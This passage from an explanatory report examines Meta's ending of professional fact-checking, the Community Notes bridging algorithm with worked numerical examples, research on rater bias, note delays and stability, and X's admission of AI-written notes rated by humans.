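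Copying also multiplies mistakes. Suppose checkers rate 100 posts and get 3 wrong. The software copies 99 of the verdicts to 500 posts each, and copies the other, a wrong verdict on a photo, to 50,000. Then 51,000 of the 99,500 copied labels are wrong, an error rate of 51%, compared with 3% for the checkers. It would therefore make sense for a second checker to confirm a verdict before the software applies it to a very large number of posts.

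Automated matching can also label a post wrongly when the fact-checker's original verdict was right. Under Meta's definition, an authentic photo of an undamaged town counts as False if someone offers it as proof that a storm did no harm but it was taken before the storm. Software that compared only the pictures would give the same label to that photo in a holiday album with the correct date, where it is not misleading. A news story that reproduces a false post to debunk it could be mislabelled in the same way. Requiring a closer match would prevent some of these errors, but would also make it easier to avoid the label by cropping the photo or rewording the caption.

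People who think a rating is wrong can appeal. Facebook explained in *Hard Questions* (2018) that publishers could contact the fact-checker to dispute the rating, or correct their article to restore its distribution. PolitiFact described a similar process for people whose posts had been labelled. The checker knows the evidence and can correct a mistake quickly, but is also being asked to admit an error. Meta does not overrule the checker. Appeals seem less suited to posts that were wrongly matched to a rating, because the checker may never have seen the post and may have nothing to correct in the original verdict. Even when an appeal succeeds, the post has already lost some readers.

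### How far professional checkers agree

One organisation's rating is enough to trigger a label, so it matters whether another organisation would have given the same rating. Markowitz and colleagues found that PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* agreed much more on which of Trump's statements were false than on how to grade them.

Other studies have found a similar pattern. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as "half true" or "mostly false". *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes on 749 claims both checked and found only one conflicting verdict, after counting minor differences in rating as agreement.

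How much checkers agree therefore depends heavily on how finely the scale divides the verdicts. If one checker rates the budget post "partly false" and another rates it "missing context", a study that sorted verdicts into "accurate" and "misleading" would count them as agreeing, but Meta's programme treats the two ratings differently. The near-perfect agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact is good evidence that checkers seldom label true claims as false, but much weaker evidence that a post would receive the same penalty from another checker.

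Organisations differ far more in what they check. Lim found that PolitiFact and the *Post* had both checked only about one in ten statements. Studies of agreement can use only these shared statements, which may be unusual. A claim that two newsrooms check is probably prominent, and it may also be easier to check than claims that only one chose. Agreement on the remaining claims could be lower.

### Small groups of laypeople

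If professionals often disagree about degrees of falsehood, ordinary people might do the job nearly as well. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* with 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence.

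The three professionals' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.62 on average, and all three chose the same category for only about half of the articles. The average rating of a small group of laypeople, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with one another.

This result is impressive because the laypeople did no research, but the comparison slightly favours them. An average of three ratings is easier to match than a single rating, because the checkers' individual errors partly cancel out. If any two checkers correlate at *r*, the expected correlation between another checker of the same quality and the average of three is

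*r* / √((1 + 2*r*) / 3).

With *r* = 0.62, this is about 0.72, so a group of laypeople that reached only 0.62 would do slightly worse than a fourth professional. It would still be a cheap and fairly good substitute for one, at least for news headlines.

The researchers also chose the articles and balanced the groups politically. On a social media platform, volunteers choose whether to take part and which posts to judge, so the study does not show that a crowd of users would perform as well.

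### Meta's reasons for ending the US programme

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checking had led to "too much censorship". In an explanation quoted by Tweakers, the company said that the fact-checkers had been too biased, which showed in what some of them chose to check and how. It also said that they had checked too much content, and that its own system had then attached intrusive labels to the posts and reduced their distribution. Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday* reported the programme's end that April and a promise by Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, that the notes replacing it would carry no penalties.

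Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, replied that fact-checking had never censored or removed posts, only added information and context. The Journal (2025), an Irish partner in the programme, likewise wrote that checkers could neither block nor remove content. These replies are accurate, but they leave out reduced distribution, which was Meta's most serious objection and can deprive a post of most of its audience even if it stays online.

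Meta itself, though, had decided how each rating affected a post. If the penalties were the problem, it could have kept the checkers and abolished the penalties, as it had already largely done for "missing context". Its stronger argument for removing the checkers was its claim that they were biased, which would still apply if a rating led only to a label.

Fact-checkers can be biased in which claims they choose to check, even if they judge those claims fairly. Suppose the supporters of two parties each publish 1,000 false posts, and checkers correctly rate 60 from one party and 30 from the other as false. A reviewer would find no mistakes in the 90 verdicts, but one party's supporters would have received twice as many labels for the same amount of misinformation. To detect this, researchers would need to take a random sample of posts, including unchecked ones, and count how many from each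 side were false. Counting labels is not enough, because one side may publish more falsehoods.

Testing for bias in judging requires a different experiment, such as showing checkers the same claim attributed to different speakers and seeing whether the rating changes. Checkers might pass this test and still favour one side in their choice of claims. Counting the claims chosen from each side would not detect biased ratings, because checkers could choose equal numbers and still rate the same claim differently depending on the speaker.

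Users help to fill the queue, so some imbalance can also arise before checkers choose which posts to check. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, and several said that people flag posts more out of political allegiance than concern for accuracy. If supporters of one party report posts more often, even a fair-minded checker who works through the queue will label more posts from the other party.

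### What crowd notes take from professional checks

In the United States, Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, which it built with the open-source algorithm of the social media platform X. Users write short notes about posts, and a note appears only if enough people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Notes can cover opinions and politicians' posts, which Meta had not allowed the professional fact-checkers to rate. A user whose post receives a note cannot appeal against it.

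Requiring agreement between opponents makes it harder for one side to impose its verdict, but does less to prevent partisan choices about which posts to write notes on. In its opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cites studies in which American contributors on X tended to write notes about posts from the other party. The requirement also affects which topics get notes, because a note about a divisive claim may never win enough support from both sides.

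Contributors still need evidence, and some of it comes from professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) studied notes written on X between January 2021 and January 2025 in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*. They started with about 1.5 million notes and removed those not in English, those on posts that contributors did not consider misleading, and those about spam, phishing or advertising. They then sorted the links in the remaining 664,000 notes by type of source, using a list of fact-checking organisations, a search for words such as "fact-check" in the web address, and GPT-4 for websites they had not classified by hand.

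At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that users had rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. An earlier study had found only 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking departments as ordinary news. Links to fact-checks were more common in notes on health, science and scams than in those on technology or sport. They were also about twice as common in notes on posts that were part of a broader false narrative or conspiracy theory, which is hard to refute in a short note.

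Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful community moderation relies heavily on professional fact-checking. Their figures support a weaker claim, because only about 7% of the helpful notes linked to a fact-check. The true dependence is probably greater, since a contributor may learn something from a fact-check and then link to the original source, or cite a news story that drew on one. But many notes need no professional help. For example, anyone can show that a photo is old by linking to the page where it first appeared. Links to fact-checks were more common among helpful notes, but this does not prove that the links made them helpful, because contributors who look for a fact-check may write better notes anyway.

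If platforms stop paying fact-checkers, the notes would probably lose the most on topics where contributors cite fact-checkers most often, such as health claims and conspiracy theories.

### What the fact-checkers want

Between May and September 2025, Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed people from organisations operating in 41 countries. One participant called crowd notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and many others took a similar view. They valued the notes' reach, and some monitored them to see which claims were spreading. They complained that notes appear too late, depend on unpaid volunteers and come from people whose methods and motives nobody can see.

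All the participants worked in a profession that crowd notes might replace, and platforms pay for much of its work, so they unsurprisingly wanted to keep professional checks. Their support for the notes is more informative because they had less to gain from it.

Many interviewees proposed dividing the work. Volunteers would handle claims that are easy to settle, such as a misattributed quotation, an old photo presented as new or a hoax that professionals have already debunked. Professionals would investigate claims that are contested, require expertise or could cause harm. In the model Bozkurt and colleagues draw from the interviews, an AI system first classifies each post and sends it to one group or the other, and volunteers can pass difficult cases to the professionals. The interviewees also discussed letting software draft notes, which most accepted only with human supervision.

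Somebody has to judge how hard or dangerous a claim is before anyone has investigated it, and may misjudge it. Checking the post about the "zeroed out" budget seems to require finding only one number, but a volunteer would also have to decide whether the remaining money was enough to run the programme. If the classifier made such mistakes more often for some topics or languages, it would add its own bias to the choice of who checks what.

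The European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested to the Oversight Board a different combination, in which certified checkers would get a "fast lane". The platform could publish their notes automatically or give their ratings extra weight. Notes on difficult topics would then appear sooner. But automatic publication would let professionals decide alone again, and people who distrust them would lose the assurance that somebody from their own side had approved the note.

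### The Oversight Board's opinion and the programme's present status

In November 2025 the Oversight Board accepted a request from Meta for advice on which countries to leave out if it extended Community Notes beyond the United States. Meta did not ask whether notes were better than professional fact-checking, and the Board did not compare them. The Board had little evidence about how well Meta's notes worked, because the company gave it only a few general figures in confidence. It relied mainly on research about X.

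In an opinion published on 26 March 2026, the Board advised Meta to initially exclude countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies, a history of organised disinformation campaigns, or persistent problems with internet access. It also advised against introducing notes during crises and long conflicts, and recommended caution before elections where the media are not free. The Board gave more weight to harm that notes could cause, such as exposing a contributor to a hostile government, than to harm they might fail to prevent.

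The Board's concern is partly about the algorithm, which on X uses a single measure of disagreement inferred from past ratings. An expert told the Board that if contributors in a country were mainly divided over a football star, the algorithm might treat agreement between the star's fans and critics as agreement between political opponents. Two hostile groups could also agree because they share a prejudice against a third. A misleading note about that third group might then pass the algorithm's test, especially if few of the group's members were contributors.

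Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it was implementing the recommendation "in part". It promised to consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed, but did not commit to leaving out any country. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* points out that the opinion is not binding.

On 9 September 2026, Meta opened registration for contributors in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. According to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*, the public will not see any notes during the test and professional fact-checking will continue unchanged, but Meta hopes that notes will eventually make it unnecessary. The countries include Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose governments have jailed critics. Hiding the notes prevents misleading ones from spreading, but contributors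 are still at risk if a government finds out who has registered. That risk was the Board's main reason for leaving such countries out at first.

The Board responded that notes were not a direct replacement for fact-checking (Geo News, *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). LatamChequea, a network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations, asked Meta to use notes in addition to independent verification. Meta's chief product officer, however, told a jury in New Mexico that the switch to notes in the United States had helped to combat misinformation (Salvatore, *Facebook's Notes System Better Handles Misinfo, Exec Says*, 2026). Mündges points out that Meta has not said what result in the Latin American test would persuade it to keep professional fact-checkers.

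The test excludes Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region. Meta has said it has no concrete plans to end the programme in Europe, according to XYZ's *Zuckerberg zmienia zdanie w kwestii cenzury?*, a Polish report from about a year after the American announcement. The Oversight Board cites media reports that Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers for 2026 but paid them less. In October 2026 the news agency AFP was still checking posts for Meta in 26 languages, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*.

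Mündges writes that users outside the United States do not see the notes that Americans write, and that Meta discourages fact-checkers in other countries from labelling posts by foreign publishers. A false story from an American publisher can therefore reach readers in Ireland or Brazil without a note or a fact-checker's label.

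## Community Notes: crowd ratings combined by a published formula

Meta took the algorithm for its American notes from Community Notes, a system on X in which a published formula combines users' ratings to decide which notes the public sees. X, then called Twitter, launched the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch.

### How a note gets published

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's first four years. To become a contributor, a user must have been active on X for six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record. New contributors can rate notes but can't write them until their score reaches 5. The score goes up when a rating matches the status the note eventually gets and down when it doesn't.

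Suppose a post shows a flooded motorway and claims the photo is from this morning. A contributor writes a short note saying it is from 2017, with a link to the newspaper that first printed it. At first only other contributors see the note, under the status "Needs More Ratings". They rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and X sends alerts about some proposed notes to gather ratings quickly from people with different points of view. If the note's score is high enough, it appears below the post for everyone. X keeps recalculating the score as ratings arrive, so the note can later disappear.

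"Helpful" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, but the formula that combines the ratings is a rule.

The programme originally used a simple majority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reconstructs it as publishing a note if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful. But contributors tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics and reject notes by opponents, so one side could publish a note by outnumbering the other. On 28 February 2022 Twitter switched to a bridging algorithm, which it said required a note to be "found helpful by people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings".

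### The formula

The software counts Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It then predicts the rating that each person will give each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is a person's tendency to give high ratings to any note. Viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle. The formula multiplies the rater's position by the note's. If both are on the same side of zero, the product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, it is negative and lowers the predicted rating. The software infers the positions from the ratings, without being given political labels, by placing people who rate the same notes alike close together.

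The software fits the model by looking for the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted ratings, plus a penalty on large values, known as regularisation. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 times the square of each leniency and helpfulness value, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint value. When viewpoint and helpfulness could explain a set of ratings equally well, the fitted model therefore mostly accounts for them through viewpoint.

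A note appears if its helpfulness score is above about 0.40 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5. X has added models and filters to this basic version, including separate models for some topics and groups of users.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, explain why regularisation lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. The penalty on a note's helpfulness stays the same however many people rate it, while the sum of squared errors grows with each rating. Suppose centrist raters on average rate a note 0.41 higher than the overall mean and their own leniency would predict. With *k* ratings, the note's helpfulness is 0.41 × *k* / (*k* + 0.15). That is 0.398 with 5 ratings, just below the 0.40 threshold, and 0.409 with 100.

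### Two notes with forty ratings each

A note can fail with more support than one that passes. Suppose, for example, that the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (leniency 0), and each rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. Forty people rate each note, and everyone who doesn't choose Helpful chooses Not Helpful.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from raters at −1 | 36 of 36 | 15 of 20 |
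| Helpful ratings from raters at +1 | 0 of 4 | 15 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings in total | 36 of 40 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Fitted helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Fitted viewpoint | −0.50 | 0 |
| Under the 84% majority rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Under the bridging algorithm | Not shown | Shown |

Note A's average rating is 1 among people at −1 and 0 among people at +1. The formula matches both averages if 0.3 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 1 and 0.3 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 0. Adding the two equations gives a helpfulness of 0.20, so the viewpoint is −0.50. For Note B, both averages are 0.75, so the viewpoint is 0 and the helpfulness is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. The penalties change these results by less than 0.002.

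In this example, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two sides' averages, minus the overall mean. Both sides count equally, even though 36 people on one side rated Note A and only 4 on the other.

Regularisation has a much larger effect when only one side has rated a note. Suppose a new note has only five ratings, all Helpful and all from people at −1. Their ratings are 0.7 above the mean, which could be because the note is good or because it suits their viewpoint. Explaining the ratings entirely by helpfulness would add a penalty of 0.15 × 0.7², or 0.0735, while explaining them entirely by viewpoint would add 0.0147. The best fit is a mixture, with a helpfulness of 0.12 and a viewpoint of −0.58, so the note doesn't appear. Another 95 Helpful ratings from the same side would leave its helpfulness at 0.12, but a single one from the other side would raise it to 0.67.

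These calculations assume the raters' values are known, but the software estimates everything at once. They also show that a single rating can decide the outcome, which is why the basic formula needs safeguards.

### Approval and accuracy

The formula measures how much approval a note gets beyond what raters' leniency and viewpoints can explain. It does not check facts, so approval from both sides is evidence of accuracy only if raters can tell whether a note is accurate and prefer accurate notes. The two sides also have to make different mistakes, because the formula cannot correct an error they share. If political loyalty causes most errors, the left and the right will tend to err in opposite directions, and a note that both approve probably has something else in its favour, such as a good source.

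A true note can fail. Suppose a post claims that crime in a city has doubled under its mayor, and a note links to accurate police figures that show a 3% fall. The mayor's supporters mark the note Helpful. Opponents mark it Not Helpful because they believe the police have stopped recording thefts. The ratings look like those for Note A, so the false claim stays uncorrected.

A false note could pass on a topic that nobody has strong feelings about. Suppose a farmer posts a genuine photo of a two-headed calf, and a note says the picture is AI-generated and links to an incorrect result from a detection website. People on both sides find the note plausible, and nobody checks with the farmer.

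Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which contributors' classifications of posts often matched those of professional fact-checkers, which is some evidence that the crowd is usually right. It is less clear how much bridging contributes to this accuracy. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the switch and 80 from after it. The later notes had a higher average score (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.155). They suggest that the change may have improved the notes, which is possible, but a sample of 160 is too small to tell.

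Bertani and colleagues have better evidence that contributors' ratings changed. Using 8,805 notes from July 2021 to September 2022, they found that contributors split less clearly into two political camps after the switch from the majority rule to bridging, although a larger share of the interactions between them were negative. Bridging gave fewer notes a definite status than the majority rule had, which they describe as trading coverage for stronger agreement. The number of contributors was growing at the same time, but the main results held among people who were active in both periods.

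Contributors still tend to write for their own side. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings from X's June 2026 data and found that 71.2% of notes were on the same political side as their author. If authors' politics made no difference, the share would be about 50%.

### Coverage and delay

Few notes reach the public. Between January 2021 and January 2025, contributors wrote about 1.6 million notes on a million posts. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 8.3% of the notes earned Helpful status, after an average of 26 hours, while 87.7% remained at "Needs More Ratings". Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% received a Helpful one.

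The low publication rate is partly intentional, since a system that published every note would also publish the bad ones. The post with the most notes, 90, was Donald Trump's August 2023 police mugshot, captioned "Election Interference, Never Surrender!" None of those notes had reached Helpful status when Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their paper. This may be the right result, because the caption is closer to a political opinion than to a factual claim.

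Newer figures don't show a clear improvement. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of notes reaching Helpful status peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025. Andreou and Sirivianos give a publication rate of 10.85% for the June 2026 data, but they left out notes with fewer than five ratings, almost none of which could have been published, so their figure can't be compared with the 8.3% for all notes.

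There also seem to be too few raters. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). Part of the increase in notes may come from automated writers such as the one that *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes.

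The shortage is worse in some smaller languages. The median note in Greek had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of Greek notes. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that if Greek notes had received as many ratings as notes in general, X would have published 11.68% of them, about the same as the overall rate.

Topic makes an even larger difference. In the June 2026 data, X published 27.2% of the notes about scams and fraud, but only 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. People on both sides object to scams, but they disagree about what is misleading in a post about a war. The system therefore publishes notes least often on the topics where political misinformation is likely to matter most.

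Delays vary widely around the 26-hour average. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), an analysis of a year of data for the research organisation ISD, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a post and its note. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims in the study's sample received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

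### Early notes and sharing

Notes reduce sharing, especially when they appear early. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a randomised test in which users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that posts receive about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appears after about 48 hours.

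Most notes come too late to have the larger effect. In one study that Mohammadi and colleagues review, notes took an average of 15 hours to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note halved the remaining 20%, it would prevent 10% of the post's total views. Since only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note get a published one, notes would prevent about 1.4% of the views of all these posts, assuming their audiences are of similar size. By this rough calculation, notes can work well on individual posts and still have a small effect on misinformation overall.

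Community Notes also don't seem to change the behaviour of people who post misinformation. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 36,077 posts that received visible notes with similar posts whose notes never appeared, and found no measurable effect.

### Simulated raters

Nobody knows how helpful each real note is, so nobody can count the good notes that the formula wrongly keeps hidden. Truong and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the notes and raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint, generated ratings from these values, and ran X's code on the ratings. They could then compare the code's decisions with those it would have made using the true values.

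When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the code left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. In a simulation with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and the uneven spread of ratings found on X, it left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished under every set of assumptions. That share rose to over 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. It also rose when raters preferred to rate notes that shared their viewpoint, and fell when they rated more notes from the other side.

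Leniency probably causes this problem because most people rate few notes. If someone has rated only ten notes and disliked eight, the software can't easily distinguish a harsh rater from one who happened to see mostly bad notes.

The simulation also wrongly published unhelpful notes, which made up almost 80% of published notes when notes were strongly polarised. A note counted as unhelpful if its true values did not meet the formula's conditions, so an unhelpful note was not necessarily false.

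These percentages come from simulated data and are not estimates of X's actual error rates. Truong and colleagues adjusted the simulation to reproduce the real mix of ratings, but they had to assume how leniency and viewpoint vary among raters. The simulated raters also rated notes exactly as the model assumes, which real people may not do. The results mainly show that the formula can make many mistakes even when every rater is honest and the model's assumptions are true. The simulations, along with cases reported by Columbia Journalism Review, also suggest that a small group of dishonest raters can keep helpful notes hidden.

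### Rewarding raters for matching the outcome

In September 2022, Twitter introduced Rating Impact, the score that contributors need before they can write notes. It rewards people for predicting whether a note will end up as Helpful or Not Helpful, which may not be the same as rating honestly. Suppose a contributor thinks a note about immigration is accurate but expects it to end up as Not Helpful. Marking it Helpful could lower her score. She can protect her score by marking the note Not Helpful or by rating a note about a cryptocurrency scam instead.

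Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs of this behaviour by comparing ratings from before and after 1 October 2022. They ran X's published code on the data to estimate each rater's viewpoint, then divided raters into a majority and a minority side. The share on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

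After the change, posts on controversial topics also became less likely than other posts to receive a first note that became Helpful. The share had been about 6% for both groups, and it rose to 12.6% for controversial topics and 19.9% for others. Both shares rose partly because Twitter relaxed the definition of "helpful" at about the same time.

These results are consistent with people conforming to protect their scores, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it because the new rule applied to every contributor at once, leaving no comparison group. Twitter also officially launched Community Notes on 6 October 2022, less than a week after the cut-off date, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. The launch could have brought in different raters and topics, though Alimohammadi and colleagues partly address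 this by showing that established users' viewpoints shifted further than those of newcomers.

The trend may also have started earlier. Bertani and colleagues found that raters were becoming less divided from March 2022, six months before Rating Impact, and attribute this to the bridging algorithm. They interpret the change as less partisan rating, while Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret a similar change as conformity. Both could be partly right, because a rater who starts judging notes on their merits can produce the same ratings as one who starts guessing how the majority will rate. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking contributors for private ratings that don't affect their scores.

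Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by their consistency rather than by their agreement with the outcome. Their method fits the usual model and calculates how far each person's ratings differ from its predictions. It then fits the model again, weighting each person's ratings by the inverse of their average squared difference. An average of 0.04 gives a weight of 25, and an average of 0.16 gives 6.25. People on the minority side keep their influence as long as the model can predict their ratings.

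On later data, the new method's predictions had a 5.7% smaller average error and a 28% smaller median error. Better predictions of ratings don't show that the system would choose more accurate notes. Someone who marks every note from their own side Helpful and every other note Not Helpful is very predictable, so the method could give them a large weight. A doctor who rejects a popular but false medical note rates it differently than the model predicts and could lose influence. Nobody has tried the method on live raters, who might change their behaviour once they knew about it.

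### Notes that disappear

A published note can lose its status and disappear when more ratings come in. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that appeared on posts between December 2022 and June 2024, and 30.2% of them later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about health or politics, or came from an account with many followers.

Publishing a note attracts more raters. The number of ratings rose by 39% immediately after a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. People whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author became more supportive, while people who usually disagreed with the author became more negative. When Chuai and colleagues removed the second group's later ratings and reran the algorithm, the notes that had disappeared scored considerably higher.

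The researchers conclude that disappearance depends less on a note's quality than on polarised or strategic rating. This may be true of many notes, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing a note's harshest critics would raise the score of a bad note as well as a good one. The researchers checked the quality of the websites that the notes cited, but not whether the notes were accurate. Some of the critics may have noticed real mistakes. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) suggests that a small group of extremely active raters also influences whether notes keep their status.

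X has tried to reduce the number of notes that appear only briefly. Under a March 2025 version of its rules, every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and up to three hours if a second model predicts that the note will lose its status. This makes notes more stable, but they also appear later, when they do less to reduce sharing.

### One line of disagreement or two

The Oversight Board worried that a single line might not represent the disagreements that matter in every country. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by giving each rater and note a second viewpoint value and predicting ratings they had kept out of the fitting. The typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint values, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so a second value helps but a third adds almost nothing.

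They interpret the stronger line as left–right politics and the other as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine are at the second line's extreme. To check that the second line did not just reflect topic, they estimated raters' positions without using any notes on those two subjects. Raters' positions on the second line still helped predict how they rated COVID and Ukraine notes, and helped more than their positions on the first. This is good evidence that raters differ in a second way that carries over between topics, but weaker evidence that the difference is trust in institutions, because the second line in this test only partly matched the one in the main analysis.

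Notes that divide raters along the trust line are published much less often. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the trust line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

Suppose a note uses figures from a health agency to correct a claim about vaccines. On both the left and the right, half of the raters trust the agency and mark the note Helpful, and the other half mark it Not Helpful. Each side's average is 0.5, so with an overall mean of 0.3 the note's helpfulness is 0.2. The formula scores the note as mediocre and politically neutral. It does not record that the raters who trust the agency thought the note was good and the rest thought it was bad.

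Adding the trust line would record this disagreement, but X would still not publish the note because its helpfulness would remain 0.2. To publish it, X would also have to change the publication rule. X could require agreement on both lines, which would be stricter than the present rule, or on only one, which would be more permissive. Under the more permissive rule, X would publish more notes based on official figures but could no longer say that the people most likely to distrust those figures had approved the notes. Andreou and Sirivianos do not choose between the two rules.

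### What the published code and data allow

Much of this research was possible only because X publishes the algorithm and the data so that anyone can audit them. Truong and colleagues could test the actual code on simulated ratings, and Chuai and colleagues could rerun it without some of the real ratings to see how the scores changed. Outsiders can also propose changes, although X is more likely to accept edits to the documentation than to the core algorithm. de la Fuente and colleagues point out that Meta and TikTok publish neither the algorithms nor the ratings behind their versions, so outsiders cannot check the companies' claims this way.

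X does not release the viewpoint values it estimates for notes, so researchers have to estimate their own. It also keeps only the newest data set online. Andreou and Sirivianos did their main analysis on ratings downloaded on 14 June 2026. By 5 July, X had replaced the file with a much smaller one, so nobody else could download the original to repeat the analysis.

Community Notes decisions are much harder for an ordinary user to understand than statcheck's. Schmidt could recalculate statcheck's results himself, but a contributor whose note fails can't recalculate its score. The score depends on the raters' leniency and viewpoints, which depend on how they rated other notes, which in turn depend on other raters. One contributor proposed a note saying that the algorithm was "so complicated you need to be an actual mathematician to understand it". Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating*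 (2025) shows that another contributor marked the note Not Helpful.

Users can still understand the principle that a note needs approval from people who usually disagree with each other. They can also check a note without understanding how the formula selected it, since 79.6% of notes in English contain at least one link. For example, a reader can follow the link to the newspaper to find out whether the flood photo is old.

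The formula matters more to people whose note failed or whose post received a note they consider wrong. X could give them a short summary of the ratings from each side. Note A's author would learn that all 36 raters on one side found it helpful and none of the 4 on the other side did. This would explain the result without mathematics, but it would also show each side that the other had blocked its notes, which could make partisan rating worse.

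## AI-written notes judged by human raters

On 2 September 2025, X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes. Software can now propose a note on a post that users have flagged, but only people can rate the note, and the bridging algorithm uses their ratings to determine whether the public sees it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement in the expectation that people and language models would write better notes together than either would alone. An AI note that nobody rates stays hidden, whereas in the lie-detection experiment with a slider, a judge who did nothing accepted the algorithm's verdict.

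### Admission, quotas and feeds

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by X's Community Notes team, explains how an AI writer qualifies to submit notes to raters. Three programs check its 50 latest notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. The third program, ClaimOpinion, is trained on past ratings to predict whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. None of these checks establishes whether the notes are true. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 went on to submit notes to raters.

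X then limits how many notes each writer can submit a day based on its hit rate, the share of its notes that end up as Helpful minus the share that end up as Not Helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers have a hit rate of 1.4% on comparable notes (10.4% Helpful minus 9.0% Not Helpful), so an AI writer must do much better than the average human writer to write notes on a large scale.

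People can write a note on any post, but AI writers must choose from feeds that X compiles from users' requests for notes and from replies asking X's chatbot questions such as "@grok is this true?" The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests. The largest has about 24,400, and a single sign of doubt is enough to include a post. AI writers start with the smallest feed and gain access to larger ones if raters approve enough of their notes. Larger feeds let AI writers respond sooner, because the median post is about ten hours old when it reaches the smallest feed and three hours old when it reaches the largest.

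### One writer, step by step

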